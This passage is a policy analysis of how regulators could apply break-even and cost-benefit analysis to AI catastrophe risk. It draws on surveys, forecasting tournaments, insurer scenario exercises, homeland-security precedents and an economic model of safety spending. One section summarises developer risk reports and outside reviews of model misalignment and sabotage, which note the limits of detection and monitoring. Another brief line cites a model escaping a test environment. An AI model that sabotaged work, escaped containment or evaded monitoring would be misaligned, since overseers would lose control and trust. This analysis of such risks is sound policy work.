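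| Measure | Test of likelihood | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Which risks developers must assess, manage and disclose |
| Anthropic's policy framework, June 2026 | "Significant risk" | Whether a government can block or deter a release |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Whether a court can block a model |

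Anthropic had used a looser test four months earlier (middle row). In its framework, it wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic (2026) recommended following SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

"Imminent" describes when a harm will happen as well as how likely it is, so a test based on it can have a different result from a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe within the next five years, and blocking it would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so blocking the model would be worthwhile if it removed more than 5% of the risk. A judge could still find that a 1% chance spread over five years was not imminent. Another model might have a 90%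 chance of causing a $1.5 billion cyberattack within a month. That risk is imminent, but its expected loss is $1.35 billion, less than the $5 billion cost of blocking the model.

The test is especially awkward for models whose weights anyone can download. Because the release can't be undone, the government would have the strongest reason to act before it. But the harm would look least imminent then, since an attack using the model might be a year away.

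Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check developers' models. A judge with no background in AI would have to decide how likely a disaster was and how soon it might happen, perhaps after hearing experts whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

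The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would not have to calculate the expected harm of a catastrophe, which in cost-benefit analysis is its probability multiplied by its size.

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, partly because evaluators under the draft would need no license and could certify themselves. Hashim also calls the draft rigid because Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model and the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, so only Congress could tighten the test. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws,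 which it called "not precise enough."

### Arguments for and against verbal tests

The main advantage of a test written in words rather than numbers is that people who disagree about the odds can still agree to it. A legislator who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1% can both vote for a law about "foreseeable and material" risks. A law that applied above a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year would also need an approved way to calculate that probability. Otherwise, a developer could choose a method that put the risk just below the threshold, at 1 in 11,000. A verbal test also lets officials respond to evidence that they have no agreed way to convert into a probability, such as a model escaping from a test environment.

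A strict word like "imminent" may also be useful when the government wants to block a product, because an administration could use a loose test to punish a company it disliked. A court hearing makes this harder. Hashim thinks fear of such punishment explains the draft, and describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch".

The drawback is that nobody can predict how officials or judges will apply the words. One official might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths material, while another might dismiss it as speculative. Neither would have to state a probability, so the public could not tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept. If officials stated probability ranges, the public could see where they disagreed, even if nobody could defend a single figure.

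Verbal tests also describe the baseline risk and give little information about how much a rule would reduce it. SB 53 comes closest to testing what difference a model makes, because it excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from another source. But that source can't be another foundation model, the broad type of AI model that the law covers. If three companies' models all give the same dangerous instructions, each company must treat the danger as its own, although fixing one model might barely reduce the risk. This is a sensible way to stop companies from excusing themselves by pointing to each other, but an analyst estimating the benefit of making just one of them comply would still have to account for the other two.

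## Working out how much risk reduction would justify a rule

An agency that can't defend a probability of catastrophe can still use break-even analysis to calculate how high the probability would have to be for its rule's benefits to match its costs. Circular A-4, which also calls this threshold analysis, recommends it when a rule has important benefits that the agency can't express in dollars. The result is a condition, such as "this rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 1 in 5,000", and someone then has to judge whether the rule meets it.

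### The calculation

For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the analysis has five steps:

1. Estimate the rule's annual cost, C.
2. Choose a catastrophe and estimate the loss it would cause, L.
3. Divide C by L. This gives the required risk reduction, the amount by which the rule must lower the yearly probability of that catastrophe.
4. Divide the result by the share of the risk that the rule removes. This gives the baseline risk needed.
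5. Judge whether the baseline risk is plausibly that high.

Suppose an AI testing rule costs $2 billion a year and the catastrophe would kill a million people. At $10 million per death, the loss is $10 trillion, so to break even the rule must lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000 ($2 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0002). If testing removes 1% of the risk, the baseline risk must be at least 2% a year, or about 18% over a decade. Someone who puts the ten-year risk at 5% should reject the rule unless they think testing would remove about 4% of the risk.

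Now suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, for a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The rule would need to cut the yearly risk by only about 1 in 1.7 million, and the baseline risk would need to be only about 1 in 17,000 a year. But this is the probability of a much worse disaster, so a person who thinks 2% is too high for a million deaths could also think 1 in 17,000 is too high for the death of the whole population.

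The table shows how the answer changes with each input.

| Annual cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Required yearly risk reduction | Yearly baseline risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| $200 million | $10 trillion | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% |
| $2 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% |
| $2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | 20% |
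| $2 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | 1 in 500 | 20% |
| $2 billion | $100 billion | 1% | 1 in 50 | 200% (impossible) |
| $2 billion | $3.4 quadrillion | 1% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| $2 billion | $3.4 quadrillion | 0.01% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 170 |

The rule clearly fails in the $100 billion row. Even if that disaster were certain to happen every year, removing 1% of the risk would save $1 billion a year at a cost of $2 billion. The other rows depend on judgment. An agency can probably estimate the cost of testing fairly closely, but it might be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the loss or the share of the risk that testing removes. An error in either changes the answer as much as a proportional error in the cost.

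If the agency pays $2 billion now for protection that arrives ten years later, discounting raises the required risk reduction by about a third at a 3% rate and nearly doubles it at 7%.

### Rules with one missing number

In *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a white paper for the US Department of Health and Human Services, Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021) write that break-even analysis works best when the agency is missing only one number. Their example is a rule against food poisoning. The agency knows what the rule costs and what people would pay to avoid an illness, but not how many illnesses the rule would prevent. If the rule cost $50 million a year and people would pay $5,000 to avoid each case, it would have to prevent 10,000 cases a year to break even. Officials could then compare that figure with the number of cases that occur each year.

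The white paper also describes a Department of Homeland Security study of protective clothing for wildland firefighters. The clothing would break even by reducing the risk of injury and death by about 3.4%, or by capturing 0.18% of the market, which meant selling 985 garments. The researchers considered both figures very low, so they concluded that the benefits probably exceeded the costs.

The method can also help with benefits that seem impossible to price. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, quotes a Justice Department analysis of a rule that gave wheelchair users more room in public toilets. For toilets with outward-opening doors, the costs exceeded the measured benefits by $32.6 million a year. People with the relevant disabilities would use these toilets about 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if they valued the added safety, independence and dignity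 at just under 5 cents per use. For toilets with inward-opening doors, which were rarer and more expensive to alter, the figure was $2.20. Most people can form an opinion about whether these benefits are worth that much per use.

An AI testing rule is a harder case because the agency lacks at least two numbers, the baseline risk and the share of that risk that testing would remove. Baxter and colleagues list as a limitation that the analyst solves for only one unknown and may have to make significant assumptions about the rest. Few people can say from experience whether a rule is more likely to cut a yearly risk by 1 in 5,000 or by 1 in 50,000.

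The white paper explains the health department's 2016 guidelines in more detail but does not add to them, and it treats break-even analysis as one of the simpler methods. At $2 billion a year, the AI testing rule would also need a formal probabilistic analysis under Circular A-4, and OMB might not accept a break-even calculation instead.

### Homeland security rules

Counterterrorism rules are the main precedent for using break-even analysis when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. The Mercatus Center's *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations* reports that by 2003, OMB had counted 69 proposed and final homeland security rules, 49 of them intended to reduce the risk of a future attack.

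US Customs and Border Protection, which wrote some of the later rules, could estimate what they would cost but not how many attacks they would prevent. Jennifer Baxter, the lead author of the health department's white paper, had worked on the border agency's analyses as a consultant. At a 2011 workshop whose proceedings were published by the research organization RAND, she explained that the country had suffered too few attacks for a statistical estimate. New risk models took too long to build and often relied on classified information that the agency couldn't publish. She added that few people wanted detailed analysis, because many felt that any rule that might prevent another September 11 was worth the money. The agency adopted break-even analysis in 2005, after OMB began to look harder at the costs and benefits of the agency's rules.

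One such rule ended an exemption that let US citizens and some foreign travelers cross the land borders without a passport. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, put the cost of the agency's preferred version at about $360 million a year. They compared this with the expected yearly loss from all terrorism in the United States, using a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The model covered dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets, with probabilities obtained by regularly asking experts for estimates. It predicted an average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property losses a year.

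Dividing the rule's cost by the total expected loss gives the share of the risk that the rule must remove to break even. The total was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on how the analysts valued deaths and injuries, so the rule had to reduce terrorism losses by 7% to 13%. When they also halved and doubled the risk, and tried a method that counted only medical costs and lost work, the range widened to 3.5% to 35%. An agency could do the same for AI if it accepted a baseline estimate of the risk. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and a rule costing $2 billion a year would have to remove 20% of it.

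Even 7% seems a lot to expect from a document check, since terrorists could enter another way or already live in the country. But the required percentage would have been lower if the insurers' model had included government buildings, indirect economic damage and the deaths of people who were not at work. LaTourrette and Willis did not decide whether the rule was justified. They wrote that a break-even analysis shows what a rule needs to achieve but can't predict whether it will.

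They also did the calculation for a single scenario, a nuclear explosion, with a slightly higher cost estimate of $425 million a year. With an average loss of $42 billion, the border rule would pay off if it prevented one explosion every 100 years. With the largest loss in the model, $625 billion, preventing one about every 1,400 years would be enough. Baxter pointed out that such results are hard to interpret when nobody knows how many attacks to expect without the rule.

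The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used the same arithmetic to criticize counterterrorism spending overall. *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011) quotes their finding that the United States had spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after the 2001 attacks, apparently without a standard cost-benefit test. They accused officials of "probability neglect": concentrating on worst cases, exaggerating what terrorists could do, and adding probabilities when they should have multiplied them. If an attack needs three steps that each have a 10% chance of success, its overall chance of success is 0.1%, not the 30% that adding would give.

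In Slate, Mueller and Stewart calculated how many attacks would have to take place each year to justify the extra spending. Their best-known answer was 1,667 attacks on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. That figure depends on assuming a fairly small attack, just as the border rule's favorable result depended on assuming a nuclear one. But readers could compare four bombings a day with what they knew about terrorism, whereas they have no similar knowledge for judging a claim that an AI rule will prevent one catastrophe every 5,000 years.

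Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, also argue that political pressure does not excuse officials from telling the public how limited the risk is, or from considering what else the money could buy. An agency doing a break-even analysis can easily overlook other uses of the money, because the calculation covers only one rule.

### Sunstein's defense and Farber's reply

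Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis as a disciplined version of something people do all the time. Suppose a property company needs to charge at least $800 a month for its apartments, and worse apartments nearby rent for $900. The company can go ahead without knowing exactly how much its own apartments will rent for.

The company can decide because it has a lower bound, and Sunstein thinks the method is most useful when an agency has one too. He gives a simplified example based on a real rule to reduce rape in prisons. The rule cost $470 million a year, and at least 160,000 rapes took place each year. The low end of the agency's range valued each rape prevented at $300,000, so the rule had to prevent about 1,600 a year, or 1% of the total, to justify its cost. The agency was confident it would prevent more than that.

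To justify the $2 billion AI rule, the agency would need a probability floor. If it could show that the baseline risk was at least 3% a year and that testing removed at least 1% of that risk, the rule would pass a cost-benefit test whatever the exact figures were. The rule would fail if the agency could show that the baseline risk was below 0.1% a year and that testing removed at most 10% of it.

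When an agency has no bounds for a value, Sunstein suggests borrowing one from similar cases, such as the value of a statistical life. That helps to price the loss from an AI catastrophe but doesn't help to estimate its probability. As a last resort, the agency can offer a "conditional justification", which states what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile and what information is missing. For example, a financial regulator might argue that a rule costing $5 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion crisis by at least 0.5 percentage points. Critics could then say which number they dispute. Sunstein accepts that in rare cases regulators will still have to choose without a calculation that settles the matter.

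Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, doubts that agencies will often have reliable bounds. Agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to give an estimate, so they may also know too little to say how high or low the true figure could be. Farber's examples of disasters that agencies failed to anticipate include the use of passenger jets as weapons, the blowout of a deep-water oil well and the nuclear meltdowns after a tsunami. Officials who approve similar projects for years without an accident can come to treat a small risk as zero.

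Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 90% chance that the baseline risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.5% a year and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is 2.45%, so the testing rule's expected benefit is $2.45 billion a year, more than its cost. An agency that considered only the more likely figure would wrongly reject the rule, because 0.5% is well below the 2% at which the rule breaks even.

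Farber thinks Sunstein gives break-even analysis a bigger role than OMB does, since OMB presents it as one of several aids, not the deciding test. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomes the method unless it diverts effort from measuring benefits. That could easily happen with AI rules, because an agency can calculate a break-even figure in minutes, while measuring how often safety tests detect dangerous abilities takes expensive research.

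For AI, Sunstein's conditional justification is easier to defend than the use of bounds. An agency can honestly state the conditions under which its rule's benefits would exceed its costs, but it needs evidence about the probability of catastrophe to claim that the rule meets them.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

Break-even analysis leaves the judgment about probability until the last step. At the RAND workshop, the economist James Hammitt showed that it uses the same information as ordinary cost-benefit analysis but arranges it differently. An agency that calculates a required risk reduction of 1 in 5,000 and then calls it plausible has estimated a probability, and should defend that estimate like any other. The workshop's participants recommended that agencies explain step by step how a rule would lead to fewer attacks. Experts could also estimate the probability that the true risk reduction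 is above the break-even point.

An agency can make almost any rule pass a cost-benefit test by assuming a bigger loss. Replacing a million deaths with 340 million makes the required risk reduction 340 times smaller. This is legitimate only if the agency also uses the probability of the larger disaster. An analysis is wrong if it combines the loss from human extinction with the probability of AI accidents in general. The $3.4 quadrillion figure is also doubtful, because it is about a hundred times the yearly output of the US economy and is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. An agency could reduce the temptation to choose a bigger loss by reporting results for several sizes of disaster, though tiny probabilities of vast losses raise problems that no choice of scenario will solve.

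A rule's side effects are easy to overlook. Baxter noted that the border agency's simpler analyses did not account for the possibility that terrorists would switch to other targets. Strict testing of large AI developers might similarly push dangerous users toward untested models. If testing lowered the yearly risk from the large developers by 1 in 5,000 but this shift added 1 in 10,000, the total risk would fall by only 1 in 10,000, half the reduction needed to justify the $2 billion rule.

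The cost estimate can also be incomplete. LaTourrette and Willis warned that their figure for the border rule might have left out lost trade with Canada and Mexico. If AI testing also delayed useful products, such as new medicines, at a cost to the public of $3 billion a year, the full cost would be $5 billion a year. The required risk reduction would rise to 1 in 2,000, and the required baseline risk would rise from 2% to 5% a year.

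Some omissions make a rule look harder to justify than it is. If testing also prevented $500 million a year in ordinary fraud and cyberattacks, the agency could subtract that from the cost, and the required reduction would fall to about 1 in 6,700. Baxter approved of counting such extra benefits but advised caution about a rule that depended entirely on them.

Break-even analysis also can't show which of several rules is best when they all pass the test. Suppose two rules each cost $2 billion a year, and one lowers the yearly risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 4,000 while the other lowers it by 1 in 1,000. Both exceed the 1 in 5,000 needed to break even, but the first has a net benefit of $500 million a year and the second $8 billion. Baxter told the workshop that the border agency had this difficulty whenever its options cost about the same. Deciding how much to spend on AI safety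 in total requires still more information, namely what each further measure would achieve.

An agency can partly fix this by calculating a separate break-even point for each addition to a rule. Suppose basic testing costs $2 billion a year and lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000, and a stricter version costs $3 billion. The stricter version as a whole needs to lower the risk by about 1 in 3,300, so it would pass even if the extra tests achieved nothing. If the extra tests are judged separately, they have to lower the risk by a further 1 in 10,000 to justify their $1 billion cost, and the agency would need evidence that they find dangers the basic tests miss.

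## Where an agency could get a probability of AI catastrophe

A break-even analysis still requires someone to judge whether the risk is high enough, and an agency would want published evidence for that judgment. Researchers, forecasters and AI developers have all assessed the danger, and insurers might be able to. To use an estimate in a cost-benefit analysis, the agency has to know which event it covers, over what period and under what policies, and how much the proposed rule would change the probability. Most published estimates are for a specified event and many are for a specified period, but estimates of a particular rule's effect are very rare.

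### Surveys and forecasts

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Since the second median was twice the first, the survey is weak support for any particular figure.

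Neither question had an end date. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median answer of 5%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.05% a year. If all of it falls in the first ten years, it is about 0.5% a year, and a rule that removed a fixed share of the risk would be worth ten times as much in that decade. The survey also didn't specify what governments would do, so each researcher's answer depended on the laws they expected.

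The median is a poor summary for this purpose because an expected value depends on how high the highest answers are, and the median doesn't reflect that. The mean answer to the 100-year question was about 14%, nearly three times the median.

Forecasting tournaments define their questions more precisely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and forecasters with strong records spent months debating. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which was the AI specialists' median. The forecasters' median was about 0.4%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap.

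Saeri and colleagues also ran their own study, which is closer to what a regulator needs. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation that Circular A-4 allows. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For the risks in their own field, experts estimated the probability of harms of different sizes over the next five years. A harm was catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new protections.

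| Study | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | None stated | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, through loss of control over AI | None stated | 10% (median) |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | About 3% (specialists), 0.4% (forecasters) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | Catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% (mean) |

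The 21.5% in the last row has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows roughly how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts, not how wrong such experts might be as a group. An agency that entered it as the range of the true risk would therefore be claiming too much precision. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies, and accept that some biases may have raised them.

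The definition of the event causes a bigger problem. The $10 trillion loss from a million deaths is a hundred times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe therefore has an expected loss of $21.5 billion if the typical catastrophe only just meets the financial threshold, and $2.15 trillion if it only just meets the threshold for deaths. An agency can't tell which figure is closer, because experts may have had different harms in mind, including a worldwide collapse of democracy, which has no price.

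The agency also can't add up the probabilities of the 24 risks. Eighteen of them are at 10% or more, so the total would be at least 180%. The categories overlap (an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons), and one disaster might set off another. The experts didn't estimate the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen.

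Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths produced much lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the stricter definition. A lower probability of a larger catastrophe can still imply a larger expected loss. If each death is valued at $10 million, 800 million deaths are a loss of $8 quadrillion, and a 0.01% chance of that is an expected loss of $800 billion.

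To get from one event to another, an agency needs further estimates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilization-scale catastrophe from the permanent outcomes, such as extinction, that might follow it or arrive without it. In symbols, if C is the catastrophe and E is a permanent outcome:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C happens) + P(not C) × P(E if C does not happen)

If the catastrophe has a 2% probability and a one-in-ten chance of leading to a permanent outcome, it contributes 0.2 percentage points to the total probability of such an outcome. If humanity also has a 0.1% chance of gradually and permanently losing power without any catastrophe, the total rises to about 0.3%. The paper gives no numbers for these terms, so an agency can use it to identify which estimates are missing, but not to obtain them.

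### Asking insurers to price a scenario

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the government copy an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Since 2017, all but the smallest insurers in the market have had to answer this "data call", and at least 90% do.

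In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how quickly the cloud service recovers. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports insured losses of $14.6 billion, 88% of them in a category of coverage that Congress did not design the program to handle. In another modeled case, losses from an attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.

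For AI, officials might write scenarios about a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with a model's help. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing these scenarios would help officials think of countermeasures, and that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already know how to estimate. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global or could set off others, in which case the exercise might have to expand so much that it would barely resemble the original.

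In a data call of this kind, insurers estimate what the attack would cost if it happened, but the Treasury doesn't ask them how likely it is. Their estimates could help an agency set L, the loss in a break-even analysis. If an AI disaster cost $14.6 billion, a testing rule that cost $2 billion a year would have to lower the disaster's yearly probability by about 14 percentage points to pay for itself. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to shift attention away from the least plausible catastrophes, but that would require insurers to judge plausibility as well as cost.

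The figure is incomplete even as a loss estimate, because insurers count only what they would have to pay out. In an earlier scenario, a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, insurers could assume that workers' compensation claims would cover only medical expenses. A regulatory analysis includes every death, whether or not the victim was insured or at work, so an agency would have to estimate the deaths itself.

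*Dark Speculation* (2025), a companion proposal by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, does call for probabilities. It describes a cycle in which an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it occurs. The agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes another story. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down.

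The mathematics comes from insurance and treats catastrophes of a given type as arriving at random at an average rate, each with a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters expected a type of attack once in 500 years, with an average loss of $50 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The expected losses from separate types can then be added.

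The stories matter because people tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those "God alone knows". Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second, where someone can at least try to estimate its cost. The total leaves out whatever remains in the third group, so it may be too low.

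Adding detail to a scenario makes its loss easier to estimate but its probability harder to use. A nerve-agent attack on those exact subway cars on a particular February morning is almost impossible, but one on some city at some time is much more likely. An agency would need many scenarios that don't overlap, or a rule for how broad a class of events each one represents. People also tend to find a scenario more believable as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

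According to EconoFact, insurers often lack confidence that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data for predicting them. Underwriters' probabilities would therefore be expert judgments much like those in the Delphi study, but from people who know more about pricing disasters and less about AI than the study's experts.

Markets could in principle provide another figure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, whose buyers would earn extra interest but lose their money if a disaster happened. If investors accepted 3 percentage points above a safe return on a bond that a catastrophe would wipe out, they would presumably put the yearly probability somewhat below 3%, since part of the extra return would compensate them for bearing the risk. Under the proposal, each developer would pay more or less according to an index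 of its safety practices. Unless investors were free to disagree with the index, the differences in what developers paid would reflect its formula rather than a market price for reducing risk. No bond market could price human extinction, because nobody would be left to settle the contracts.

### Developers' risk reports and outside reviews

AI developers know more about their own models than survey respondents do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to mid-July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report considers three dangers: misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The report does not cover every risk.

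Anthropic gives its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If it has, it thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". These ratings don't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, which an analyst would want to know.

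METR, which evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, has reviewed several such reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the risk very low but not negligible, and several of the supporting claims weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

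An agency couldn't enter this verdict in a cost-benefit table, because "low" might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. For a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss would be $100 billion in the first case and $100 million in the second. The verdict also covers one company's models at one date, while a testing rule would apply to several companies for years. If the risk was low because the models were not yet capable enough, the verdict may not hold for the next model.

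The doubt about detection is more damaging, because how far a favorable verdict should lower the agency's estimate depends on how often reviewers mistake a high risk for a low one, which nobody has measured. Suppose an agency starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and reviewers always recognize a low risk as low. A verdict of "low" would reduce that 10% only to about 8% if reviewers call a high risk low 80% of the time, but to about 0.6% if they do so 5% of the time.

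In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. An agency that relied on such evidence would have trouble defending it in public comments or in court, much as the border agency did with classified models of terrorism.

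These documents are more useful for estimating parts of the calculation. Anthropic's include evaluations of the automated systems that monitor its models' work inside the company. An agency that wanted to require monitoring could ask several developers for comparable results and use them to estimate how often monitoring would catch a model doing something dangerous.

### Estimates of how much a rule would help

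The Delphi study comes closest to a general estimate of how much policy could reduce AI risks. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for a second set of probabilities, assuming that organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. The probabilities were lower for all 24 risks. The table shows the four largest reductions that the study highlights.

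| Risk | No new protections | Pragmatic efforts | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 |

For a loss of $100 billion, a fall of 10 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe over five years is worth $10 billion, or $2 billion a year, which happens to equal the cost of the AI testing rule in the break-even example. For a loss of $10 trillion, it is worth $200 billion a year. But these are the benefits of everything governments and companies might sensibly do, not of one testing rule.

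The study can't isolate one rule's share, because its experts never saw a list of measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers to a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing system with inspectors.

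The experts were also told to suppose that the measure was cost-effective, which is what an agency does a cost-benefit analysis to find out. The comparison scenario is a poor match for a regulatory baseline because it holds protections at their 2025 level, so some of the fall in the table would probably happen even without the measure.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute obtained narrower estimates by asking 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. With that capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models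 against misuse. Most of the specialists expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that a model already did.

This study has a defined event, a yearly period and a named set of measures, so an agency can use it to calculate a benefit. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people and each death were valued at $10 million, a fall in probability from 1.5% to 0.4% would be worth $11 billion a year, and more if the typical epidemic killed more people. However, the deaths could happen anywhere in the world. If they were spread in proportion to population, the domestic benefit would be about $440 million a year. The difference between the two medians may also not match any one specialist's estimate of the reduction, so the agency would need each specialist's figures with and without the measures.

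Much of the reduction might come from DNA screening, which is not an AI rule, so the protections on AI models would need a separate estimate. An agency could commission a similar study for its own testing rule, giving the experts the draft text and asking about each provision. It could also ask about intermediate steps, such as how often the tests would miss a dangerous ability and how often a developer would release a model that had failed them. Researchers could check the estimate of how often tests miss dangerous abilities by experiment.

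## How much to spend on AI safety, and whether a minimum probability is enough

An agency may not need a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe if even a low probability would justify acting. The best-known argument of this kind is in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which estimates what share of its income a country should spend on lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones asked in a 2024 paper whether companies should develop advanced AI, but here assumes that they will do so in any case. The calculation covers a country's total spending on safety, so it can't show whether a particular rule is worthwhile.

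### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, people divide their income over about ten years between consumption and safety spending. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or does not. People who spend more on safety consume less now but are more likely to live out the rest of their lives. They choose their safety spending, x, to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

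Here y is income, c is consumption and u(c) is the satisfaction people get from it. The probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as spending, x, rises. V is the value of the life that remains after the ten years, and β discounts it.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

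u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

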